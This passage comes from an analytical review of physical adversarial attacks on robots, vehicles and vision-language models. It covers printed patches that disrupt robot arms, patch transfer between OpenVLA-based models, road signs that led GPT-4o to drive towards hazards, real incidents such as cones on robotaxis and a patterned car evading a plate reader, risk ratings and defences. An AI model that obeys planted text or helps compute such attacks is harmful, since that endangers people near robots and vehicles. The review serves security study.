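The control, a patch of random noise, raised the failure rate by only about five points. An unfamiliar object in view therefore isn't enough to disrupt the model, and the computed pattern accounts for the rest of the adversarial patch's effect.

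A missed cup and a violent swing count equally toward a failure rate, so the group also measured how far each movement strayed, as a percentage of the largest possible error. This second measure is more relevant to anyone standing near the robot. Along one axis, a standard attack and the new one both made 99.8% of attempts fail, but the average error was 14.1% with the standard attack and 21.0% with the new one.

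The group then printed a patch and placed it in view of a real industrial arm, a Universal Robots UR10e with a single fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects, the attack succeeded more than 43% of the time, and the arm sometimes moved erratically. This is solid evidence that a printed patch can disrupt a real arm, although the success rate was less than half the rate in the simulator. Without knowing how often the real arm failed with no patch, it is hard to tell how many of its failures the patch caused. In the simulator, the model failed nearly a quarter of the time without any patch.

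Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned from a narrow range of robots and camera positions, so that a picture of a joint misleads them about where the arm is. A robot could check for this, because its physical structure limits where its joints can be. Four standard defences, including image compression, did little to stop most of the attacks.

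### Patches that transfer between robot models

Computing these patches required the weights of OpenVLA or a closely related model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to attack models without using their weights. They computed patches on versions of OpenVLA and tested them on models they had not used to compute the patches.

Their method attacks the image features, the vectors that pass from the image encoder to the language model. Suppose that one model's features are roughly a linear function of the other's. Then

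‖change in the target's features‖ ≥ σ · ‖change in the surrogate's features‖ − ε.

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the linear function can scale a change, and ε limits how much the part that doesn't fit the function can vary. If σ is reasonably large and ε is small, a patch that greatly disturbs the surrogate's features must also disturb the target's. The group found that a single linear function explained only about 65% of the variation between two models. The inequality also covers only features, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will move wrongly.

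Two further terms in the search concern language. One makes the most important words of the instruction draw on the patch more than on the objects in the scene. The other makes the patch's features resemble those of simple phrases such as "pick up" or "left". Neither term seems to have added much to the attack. In the group's own comparison, robots completed 61.5% of tasks under the full attack, and 62.5% or 63.5% when one of these two terms was removed. When the terms that disturb the features were removed instead, robots completed 85.75%.

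The table gives the share of tasks that the robots completed, again all in simulation.

| Target model | Relation to OpenVLA | No patch | Patch from simulated data | Patch from recordings of real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | Built on it, then trained further on all four groups of tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | Built on it, in four versions, each trained further on one group | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
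| π0 | Different design and training data | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The patch almost disabled a model built on the same base model as the surrogate, but it lowered the average for π0, an unrelated model, by only six to nine points. Each average comes from 400 attempts, so the drop is probably real.

Results for the middle row vary with the type of task. The surrogate used to make the simulated patch had extra training on LIBERO's long tasks. The OpenVLA-oft version trained on those same tasks completed only 3% of them under attack, while the other three versions completed 43% to 66% of theirs. This is partly because long tasks have many steps, which give an error more chances to cause failure, and the patch made with recordings of real robots also disrupted them most. But the overlap in training between the surrogate and this version probably contributed too. If so, a manufacturer can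 get some protection by training an open model further on its own private data, though not enough to rely on.

Patch size also made a large difference. With patches from real recordings, robots running OpenVLA-oft completed 79.75% of tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5% and 20.75% at 10%. If the camera's view is a metre wide at the table, a square patch covering 5% of a square image is about 22 centimetres across. That is much bigger than a sticker, though it might pass for a mat or a box lid on a cluttered workbench.

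Lu and colleagues also tried their patches on a real arm, in three tasks repeated three times, and every attempt with a patch failed, wherever the patch was. These trials can show that transfer to a real arm is possible, but there are too few to estimate how often the attack works or to separate the patch's effect from ordinary failures. Nearly all the evidence for transfer between robot models therefore comes from simulation.

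### Shared models

An attacker who targets a robot built on OpenVLA can download the base model, whereas carmakers keep their sign-recognition networks private. The attacker's advantage grows as more manufacturers build on the same few models. When robots run on unrelated models, as the figures for π0 show, one patch will disrupt some of them and leave the rest working almost normally.

An attacker may not need a surrogate. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026) describes patches that look natural and are meant to steer a robot towards one chosen action. It considers both an attacker who has the model's weights and one who can only send the model images and instructions and record the movements it predicts, as someone who bought the same robot might be able to do. Earlier patches were garish and depended on the weights, and the paper aims to address both weaknesses.

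When developers control a drone with a commercial model such as GPT-4o, an attacker can also query that model for a small fee and test a sign on it. However, a company that hosts its model can change it for every customer at once, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until each robot's manufacturer replaces it.

### Whether better reasoning helps

A model that reasons step by step might ignore a sign saying that a crowded roof is safe to land on, as a person who saw the crowd would. Burbano and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is one reason their ordinary patch did so badly, because the patch targeted only the final answer and the model still described the scene before answering. They did not run the same test with the reasoning switched off, so this explanation is a guess.

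GPT-4o followed the signs even when it had recognised the hazards. In the robot car test, its written explanation mentioned the sign and noted that the car could hit a wall or an object if it moved forward. It then gave the command to proceed because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In a driving scene, the model identified the pedestrians and other vehicles but answered "turn left" towards people who were crossing. More reasoning doesn't obviously fix this, since the model also reasons from the words on the sign.

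The PhysPatch results show no clear trend across models. GPT-4.1 resisted the patch better than the older GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it better than either, but Llama's 90-billion-parameter model did about as badly as LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter model. Differences between image encoders could explain these results as easily as differences in reasoning. Guo and colleagues also tested four models designed for reasoning and report that their patch outperformed earlier methods on those too. The older DAPatch scored 0.6% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.3% on the version that reasons before answering, but both rates are too close to zero to show much about the effect of reasoning.

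Measurements support the claim that shared models let attacks transfer between systems, but there is little evidence that a model's reasoning protects against them. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a newer one might well reject a sign that contradicts the rest of the scene. The CHAI experiments can't establish whether it would, so a developer would have to test each model with signs designed against it.

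Simpler remedies also have drawbacks. Requiring proof that an instruction comes from an authorised person could work in a home with a known set of users, but Burbano and colleagues point out that it fails on a public street or in a disaster area. Filtering out all text would also remove the roadworks board that the model was supposed to read. A developer could instead let signs make a vehicle more cautious but never less, so that it obeys a sign to stop but ignores a sign to go. That rule would have protected the pedestrians in the driving test, but it would also let anyone halt the vehicle with a handmade sign, and would leave it waiting at the roadworks after the worker had waved other traffic through.

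## What people have done to deployed systems

Researchers made nearly all the stickers, road patches and umbrellas described in the earlier sections, and did so to study the machines. Several security researchers think someone who wanted to cause harm would usually choose a simpler method.

### The case for simpler attacks

In 2018, when the stickered stop sign was the field's standard example, Gilmer and colleagues objected that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. A sign lying on the ground defeats every model, from every angle and in any light, whereas computed stickers may not transfer to the car's model. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so the makers of driverless cars have to prepare for missing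 signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other popular examples. A driver could put a computed pattern on a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person can review the photograph, and a misreading makes a review more likely. Mud would hide the plate from the reviewer too. Someone trying to pass a guarded face-recognition gate would prefer a good disguise, which fools both the guard and the camera, to patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could defeat only by making imperceptible changes, and found no convincing case.

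*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms in screenshots. In July 2022 it was uncertain about 9,174 pages and referred them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The 100 pages used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). The researchers thought it unlikely that any phisher had computed a gradient, though they could not rule it out.

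The way they chose the pages weakens this evidence. A computed pattern that worked very well would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached an analyst. Phishers can also put up many pages cheaply and keep whichever ones survive, while someone attacking cars gets fewer tries unless they buy a car to practise on.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the phishers' behaviour by its cost. Their argument can be put as a rough sum. For each method, an attacker's expected gain is

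P·B − C − Q·L,

where P is the chance that the attack works, B the benefit if it does, C the cost of preparing it, Q the chance of getting caught and L the loss that would follow. For a knocked-over sign, P is high and C is almost zero. A computed sticker has a lower P and a much higher C.

Mounting an attack mostly takes people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winners sent the detectors only 320 queries, but the work took two people 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, sent 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Researchers who measure effort by the number of queries would rate the winners' attack as easier, although it took far more work.

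Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made a similar calculation for companies. Suppose that a model is right with probability A, that a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack succeeds. A more robust model treats attacks like any other input, but its accuracy is lower by z. If all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer costly errors only when

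z < p·A.

With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the company can accept a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If one input in a million is an attack, the limit falls to less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an error under attack may do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would raise the limit. A missed stop sign is about as dangerous whether glare or a sticker caused the miss, but an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction.

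Apruzzese and colleagues accept that capable attackers may start using adversarial methods later. Raff and colleagues advise governments and banks to take these methods seriously now, because a government's opponents include other states with enormous resources.

### Cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis in San Francisco. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes how the car then flashed its orange lights and stayed where it was. The group did this dozens of times over a few months to cars run by Waymo and Cruise. Mission Local reported that the group stopped a car from each company within 45 minutes on one night, and that company staff could arrive within about ten minutes to free a car.

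The activists objected to companies using the city as a testing ground, and a state regulator was about to vote on letting both companies expand. In KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, one member said the group wanted regulators to listen to the people affected. The group wanted publicity, so it had no reason to hide what it was doing. Nothing suggests that its members knew anything about the cars' machine-learning models, and they used ordinary cones rather than objects optimised to fool them.

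It isn't clear that the cone caused a vision model to make a mistake. Neither company explained to KQED why the method worked. Ziwen Wan, a University of California, Irvine researcher who had studied open-source driving software, said developers make these cars very cautious, so they sometimes stop when it would be safe to drive on. If that was the reason, the car may have correctly detected an object in front of it and followed a rule to stay still.

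Apruzzese and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers made real cars stop with flat images of human figures. The cars' software worked as intended, because its developers had given priority to anything shaped like a person. An attacker can exploit a cautious rule like this without finding any flaw in the model, and a more accurate model would not remove the weakness.

Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet. This is plausible, since each cone stopped one car and Cruise was running about 100 cars by day and 300 at night. The company also warned that blocked cars could cause congestion for other road users. The incidents are three years old, and developers may have changed how their cars respond since then.

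### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on Engels air base in Russia, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers there. Some missiles compare sensor readings taken near the target with stored images. If the tyres were meant to mislead these self-guided missiles, Russia was using a physical hiding attack in wartime.

The main source for this explanation is Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who mentioned the tyres at a public discussion in September 2024. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents her remarks as confirmation by the US military, but her quoted words are less definite. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have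 difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

That is a statement about vision models in general. In the quoted remarks, Moore does not say how the United States knows what Russia intended, or that any missile missed because of the tyres. Other outlets were more careful. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) said in its text that the tactic was "likely" meant to confuse missiles, and Business Insider reported only that tyres can confuse such weapons. Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, and some observers thought they might be meant to shield the aircraft.

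The weapons in question may not use neural networks either. The War Zone's earlier article *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggested that the tyres broke up the aircraft's infrared outline to confuse cruise missiles that match their target against a stored image. Such matching can work without a trained model. If these missiles work that way, anything that makes the aircraft look different from the stored image might help, and nobody would need to compute a pattern. There is no sign that Russia computed one, and what it knew about the missiles' software is not public.

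The tyres were therefore plausibly meant to confuse image-matching weapons. That is perhaps the most likely purpose, but the public evidence doesn't establish it, and there is even less evidence about whether the tyres worked.

Moore was concerned about how quickly armed forces can adapt. If users could label new pictures of aircraft with tyres and retrain the model themselves, the trick would soon stop working. If retraining took six months, she said, the other side could put something else on the wings the next day. Crude objects therefore have another advantage in a long contest, because replacing them takes little preparation, while a computed pattern may need a new search each time the model changes.

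### A patterned Toyota and a plate reader

On 7 August 2026, a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a patterned vinyl wrap drove past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and roof racks. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that the camera recorded the Yaris but the software did not classify it as a car.

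Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, made the pattern as part of a project to defeat automated surveillance. Unlike the activists and, as far as anyone knows, the Russian air force, he used optimisation. According to *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026), a reinforcement-learning model, which improves by trial and error, generated the patterns. Swearingen says he ran about 31 million tests in roughly a year. At about one test per second, a computer must have run almost all of them on models he had available.

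If Swearingen did not have Flock's own software, the pattern worked against a model he didn't know. He told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others, and that he is still looking for one that works on many. Researchers also found that many stop-sign and robot patches transferred poorly to other models.

The 31 million tests show how much work went into the pattern, but they are weak evidence of how often it works on a real Flock camera. The only public evidence of that is one drive. A single success is compatible with almost any success rate above a few per cent, and interpreting it also requires knowing how often the same camera misses an unwrapped Yaris. Swearingen told TechCrunch "We proved it was effective", TechSpot reports. Donut Media, the car channel that worked with him, had not yet released its video when Carscoops wrote about the test.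 Swearingen had an interest in a good result, since a fundraising campaign he started that week had brought in more than $40,000.

The car was moving, but the attack targeted a fixed camera, and no machine steered or braked because of the error. The test is therefore evidence that an optimised object can affect a commercial vision system outside a laboratory, but not that it can misdirect a vehicle.

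Others have tried to confuse plate readers with clothing and stickers. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes clothes that the designer Kate Rose presented at an earlier Def Con. They are printed with what look like number plates, which can be designed without computing gradients. The journalist Benn Jordan showed a clear sticker for a real plate. According to Carscoops, people could read the plate through the sticker, but software could not read it reliably.

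Jordan's sticker answers Gilmer and colleagues better than the wrap does. Their argument about number plates assumed that a person might check the photograph before a driver paid a fine. A network of plate readers records huge numbers of passing cars for later searches, and if the software records one wrongly, nobody has a particular reason to look at the picture. Mud on the plate might also defeat the software, but a police officer could stop the car for it. The brightly patterned Yaris has the same drawback. Raff and colleagues make this point about a patterned sticker worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, since anyone watching can see that the wearer has something to hide.

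### The record of incidents

None of the cases above involved the malicious use of an optimised object against a moving vehicle, and published incident reviews contain no confirmed case either.

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The phrase "adversarial machine learning" returned six results and "evasion" returned two. In a 2023 talk, they said they had found no evidence in the database of real incidents caused by adversarial examples.

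Raff and colleagues took a list of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American research organisation, and added well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They asked whether each attack had happened outside research and with intent to harm, and found that many of the supposedly real-world cases met neither condition. None of the eight cases they examined in detail involves a vehicle. In one, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office and took about $77 million. Criminals can rarely profit from misdirecting a stranger's car, though they do attack vision systems when there is money to be made.

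Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 security incidents of all kinds from earlier and new reports. They found that published accounts usually leave out too much about the company and its system for anyone to study the attacker's motive. *Position* (2024), a proposal for reporting such incidents, concludes that they do not yet seem widespread. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptics' claim for software that detects intruders in computer networks, citing Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients.

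These reviews do not rule out such attacks, because a search for two phrases finds only reports whose writers already suspected one. If a car misses a stop sign, its log may look the same whether the cause was low sun, a dirty lens or an adversarial sticker. The attacker may also have removed the sticker before anyone checks, so the operator would probably record a perception failure.

A company that had kept the camera images could digitally replace the suspicious object with a plain surface, run the model on the images again and see whether the error disappeared. If it did, the company would know that the object caused the error, but not whether anyone had designed it to. Apruzzese and colleagues had the same difficulty with the phishing pages, where they could not tell whether an attacker had computed an image or guessed one that happened to work. In their talk, they asked whether real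 attackers compute gradients and concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that deadly attacks of this kind are not common, but poor evidence about minor ones. Investigators would go to the scene of a fatal crash and probably look at the road signs, whereas few people would examine the road after a car braked for no obvious reason. If investigators recognised one attack in ten, there would still be about a 5% chance that they had missed all of 28 attacks (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05).

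### What a computed pattern can add

The sceptics mostly compare how well each attack works and how much it takes to prepare. Defenders of the research reply that a computed pattern can go unnoticed, affect machines but not people, and leave doubt about whether anyone meant harm. In the sum above, these advantages lower Q, the chance of getting caught, or raise B by letting the attack continue longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability and more time before anyone detects it.

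An attack with a low success rate can affect more cars than a reliable one if it stays in place longer. For example, if a bag over a stop sign works on every car but the council removes it after one day, it affects one day's traffic. A sticker that works on 5% of cars and stays up for 30 days would affect the equivalent of a day and a half. The bag would still be more likely to cause a crash on the evening it was put up.

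The comparison with a fallen sign also fits hiding attacks better than other kinds, because knocking something over won't steer a car out of its lane or draw a drone closer. In the earlier tests, computed patterns were better than a painted white line at steering cars out of their lanes, and better than an ordinary umbrella at drawing drones closer.

The cases outside the laboratory support the three claimed advantages only in part.

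| Case | Could people overlook it? | Did it affect machines but not people? | Was there doubt about intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones on robotaxis | No | Yes, since a human driver would have removed the cone | No |
| Tyres on bombers | No, satellites photographed them | Unknown | Yes, about their purpose |
| Patterned Toyota | No | Yes, in one test | No |
| Clear sticker on a number plate | Probably | Yes, as reported | Possibly |

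The evidence best supports the claim that these objects affect machines but not people, though the cones did this without any computation. Only the plate sticker both affected machines alone and had a good chance of going unnoticed. For vehicles and drones, the evidence that people overlook these objects comes from researchers' surveys, such as those on the road patch and the umbrella.

No attacker is known to have benefited from doubt about whether an attack on a vehicle was deliberate, though a successful case might never become known. Simple attacks can also leave such doubt. People would probably blame the wind for a fallen stop sign, and vandals for a strip of tape like the one that misled two Teslas. After a crash, a sign on the ground would give investigators an obvious explanation, but they would be more likely to blame the car if the sign were standing and looked normal apart from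 some graffiti.

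## Which deployments are most exposed

In the known incidents, people who wanted to interfere with a machine chose methods that took little effort. Whether a computed adversarial object could be the easiest choice depends on the machine, where it works and who can get near it. Vehicle engineers' standard method for weighing an attack's difficulty against its harm is useful for comparing two attacks on the same car, but less useful for comparing a car with a drone.

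### How vehicle engineers rate an attack

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, aims in part to help vehicle engineering keep up with changing attack methods (ISO/SAE, 2021). Under the standard, engineers list the ways an attack could cause harm, work out how an attacker might carry it out, and rate its impact and feasibility.

Impact runs from negligible to severe, in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Synopsys, a software company, stresses that engineers must judge it from the road user's side, so damage to the carmaker's business doesn't count. Feasibility is high when an attack takes little effort. The risk R is then a function of both:

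R = F(impact, feasibility).

The standard recommends several ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, listed here as they appear in the comparison in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025).

| Factor | Points, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A week 0, a month 1, six months 4, three years 10, longer 19 |
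| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that elapsed time includes both finding the weakness and carrying out the attack.

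### A camera feed and a roadside object

Suppose an attacker wants a production car to miss a stop sign, and the carmaker keeps its vision model secret. The ratings below are the author's own, and another assessor could reasonably rate any of them one step higher or lower.

| Factor | Pixel-level attack on the camera feed | Computed pattern at the roadside | Copy of a known roadside object |
|---|---|---|---|
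| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Low | High |

The pixel-level attack requires experts in electronics and machine learning, a device built for the car's camera link, and time alone with the car. The printed-pattern attack requires a car of the same type to study and some computing power, but the attacker can reach a sign whenever the street is quiet. Both attacks require confidential knowledge of the vision model.

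Window of opportunity accounts for nine of the 14 points between the two attacks, which fits the opening section's argument that access is the main difference between them. Knowledge adds nothing to the gap, but it helps keep the roadside attack's feasibility low. If a pattern computed on public models transferred well to the car, the seven points for knowledge would disappear and the roadside attack's total would fall to 15, which is rated medium feasibility.

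The last column rates an attacker who copies an object that already works, such as the strip of tape that fooled two Teslas. The months the inventor spent developing it no longer count, so almost anyone could carry out the attack. Copying helps the pixel-level attacker much less. Even with a ready-made device, someone proficient (3) would have to fit bespoke equipment (7) during a difficult window of opportunity (10), for a total of 20 points, or low feasibility.

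Missing a stop sign could kill someone whichever attack caused it, so the safety impact is always severe and the attacks are ranked by feasibility. By this method, the printed object is the greater risk. A malicious software update is an exception. It would need no time alone with a car and no special hardware, and even if the attacker needed strictly confidential knowledge, such as the maker's signing keys, the total would be 4 + 8 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 24. That is in the same band as the computed pattern, and the update could reach every car.

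The method's points measure the effort an attack takes but leave out how often it works once it is in place, so a pattern that fools one passing car in 20 can get the same rating as one that fools them all. The rating also may not rise when thousands of cars share a weakness, because engineers judge impact from the road user's perspective.

Another recommended method bases its feasibility rating only on how close the attacker has to get, with remote network attacks rated the most feasible. This suits computer intrusions but not a sticker on a sign, because the attacker never comes near the car's electronics. Röttgermann and colleagues expect the recommended methods to give different ratings for the same attack, so a carmaker's choice of method could affect whether it treats printed objects as a serious risk.

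### Six settings side by side

Comparing whole deployments requires asking some questions that the points don't cover. The entries in this table are the author's judgements about typical machines.

| Setting | Who can place an object in view | How long it stays there | Independent sensing | Human fallback | How widely one model is shared | Worst likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driver assistance | Anyone by the road | Days or weeks on a sign, less on a busy road | Varies, and often none for reading lane lines | A driver, if alert and quick enough | All cars with the same system | High-speed crash |
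| Driverless taxis with several sensors and maps | Anyone by the road | The same, unless the operator avoids the street | Lidar, radar and maps | Remote staff, mostly when the car asks | One operator's fleet | Crash, or a blocked street |
| Camera-only driverless cars | Anyone by the road | The same | Other cameras, with the same weakness | Remote staff, and some cars have no controls | The fleet and privately owned cars | High-speed crash with nobody able to brake |
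| Tracking drones | The person being followed | Minutes, aimed at the camera | Little on some light models | A pilot, if watching | All drones of one type | Lost drone, or injury to someone nearby |
| Delivery robots | Any pedestrian | Minutes by hand, days on a fixed route | Varies | Remote staff and passers-by | One operator's fleet | Robot in the path of traffic |
| Factory and warehouse arms | Staff, visitors and suppliers | Until someone clears it away | Guards and safety scanners, where fitted | Staff with a stop button | Possibly many makers, through open models | Crushed hand or worse |

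Camera-only driverless cars have the worst combination of risk factors in the table. They move fast among people, anyone can put an object in front of them, and they have neither a driver nor a different type of sensor to catch an error. Supervised cars share most of these weaknesses, but their driver can brake or steer if they notice the error in time. The road-patch study showed that the driver may have less than a second to notice.

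Tracking drones are easier to attack, and researchers have brought down commercial models without knowing their software, but the likely harm is smaller. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 193,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 250-gram drone at 5 metres per second carries about 3. A 50-kilogram delivery robot at 6 km/h carries about 70, so it is unlikely to kill anyone by hitting them. The greater risk is that it rolls off a kerb and makes a car swerve.

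A factory arm can cause serious injury, but few outsiders can put an object in front of it. Warehouses are more open than they look, because anyone can print a pattern on a parcel and mail it. A factory arm's strongest protection is usually equipment independent of its vision model, such as a fence or a scanner that cuts the power when a person comes too close. A robot that works beside people without such equipment would rank much higher.

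### Driverless taxis in late 2026

The distinction between the two kinds of driverless car matters more than it did a year ago, because both now carry passengers in the same cities. Alphabet's Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). By November it operated in 15 American cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026).

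Tesla's fleet is much harder to count. The Texas register of automated vehicles listed 42 Teslas in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on the register in mid-November.

A registered car does not necessarily carry riders. In September, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported only eight active cars in Austin over one week. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) cites a crowd-sourced tracker that listed more than 1,300 cars in the entire fleet in December.

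Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* notes that all of Tesla's Californian robotaxis have a safety driver behind the wheel. Tesla did not say whether its 10 million "autonomous" miles include supervised ones. The number of camera-only cars driving with nobody at the wheel is therefore uncertain, but clearly growing. About half of Tesla's registered Texas fleet are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who saw the car heading for an obstacle could not take over.

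Waymo (2024) announced 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its current system. Waymo (2026) says lidar and radar provide a backup when something limits a camera's view, and describes new 17-megapixel cameras. Sharper cameras help the car read distant signs, but they should also pick up a printed pattern from further away, judging by the pixel arithmetic for stop signs.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of attacks and defences by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, notes that Tesla deliberately leaves lidar and radar out of its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems. A car with overlapping cameras can measure some distances by comparing views, but a pattern on the road appears in every view.

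The misshapen traffic cone fooled both camera and lidar. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, therefore goes too far in claiming that an adversarial example for one sensor's model cannot mislead both. But a printed sign or a road patch is much easier to make than that cone, and lidar measures the true shape of either one.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a detailed map as one more input, so the onboard computer can still respond to changes such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A map can therefore contradict a false permanent sign, but it helps little with a false temporary one, because the car has to obey some signs that aren't on its map.

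Waymo also has a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This could stop a car from swerving into a detected obstacle, but it may not help with a hidden one, because Waymo doesn't explain where the system gets its information. The company uses vision-language models for hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals. Misleading printed words could in principle affect those hints, but Waymo considers the models too slow for real-time control, so a false hint would still have to get past the faster parts of the system.

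In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. They advise the car but don't steer it, and the car can reject their advice. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the car contacts them when it meets something ambiguous and gets advice within seconds. The assistants don't watch for trouble themselves.

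Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped for a strange poster and needs help deciding whether to continue. It offers very little protection against an object that leads the car to make a high-confidence error, because nothing prompts the car to request help. Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that Tesla also told lawmakers its vehicles rely on remote operators.

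A printed object seems most likely to make a taxi with lidar, radar and a map stop needlessly, while a camera-only car seems more likely to also miss obstacles or follow a wrong path. This judgement is based on the design of the two systems. The published attacks on Teslas used cars from 2019 or earlier, whose networks were very different from those that drive a Cybercab.

### What a stronger model can offer

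Engineers can also try to make the vision model itself harder to fool. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 237 papers, 79 of them specifically on autonomous systems. Of those 79, 33 were about defences, and all but one of the 33 date from 2020 or later. The reviewers compare defences by whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, explain their decisions and need only modest hardware. A moving machine most urgently needs real-time speed and low hardware demands, and several of the strongest methods have trouble meeting those two requirements.

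**Adversarial training** exposes the model to attacks while it learns. With the notation of the opening section, the developer looks for the weights w that minimise

average over s of [ max over p of J(f_w(R(p, s)), y) ].

The inner search finds the surface p that degrades the current model's performance the most, and the outer search adjusts the weights to withstand it. If each inner search takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. The finished model runs no slower, which makes the method attractive for a car.

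Even the simplest form of the problem remains unsolved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The best ordinary models label nearly all of these pictures correctly. When the pictures were altered with small adversarial changes to their pixels, the best model in the study labeled 74% correctly, a record at the time. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy on altered pictures would level off at around 90% with larger models and more data.

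A vision model that resists faint changes to an image may still be fooled by bold patches, so a carmaker would have to train it on physical patterns as well. This works best against patterns like the ones used in training. In the road-poster study, for example, retraining nearly eliminated one type of ghost vehicle but not a more varied type.

Certified patch defences can prove that no patch up to a given size will change the classifier's answer for an image. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs the classifier, then repeats this with the mask in other positions. The masks are large enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is placed. If all the answers agree, the method accepts that answer. If some disagree, it adds a second mask to find out which answer stays the same once the patch is covered. The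 proof holds for an image if the classifier gives the right label under every possible pair of masks, whatever pattern the attacker prints.

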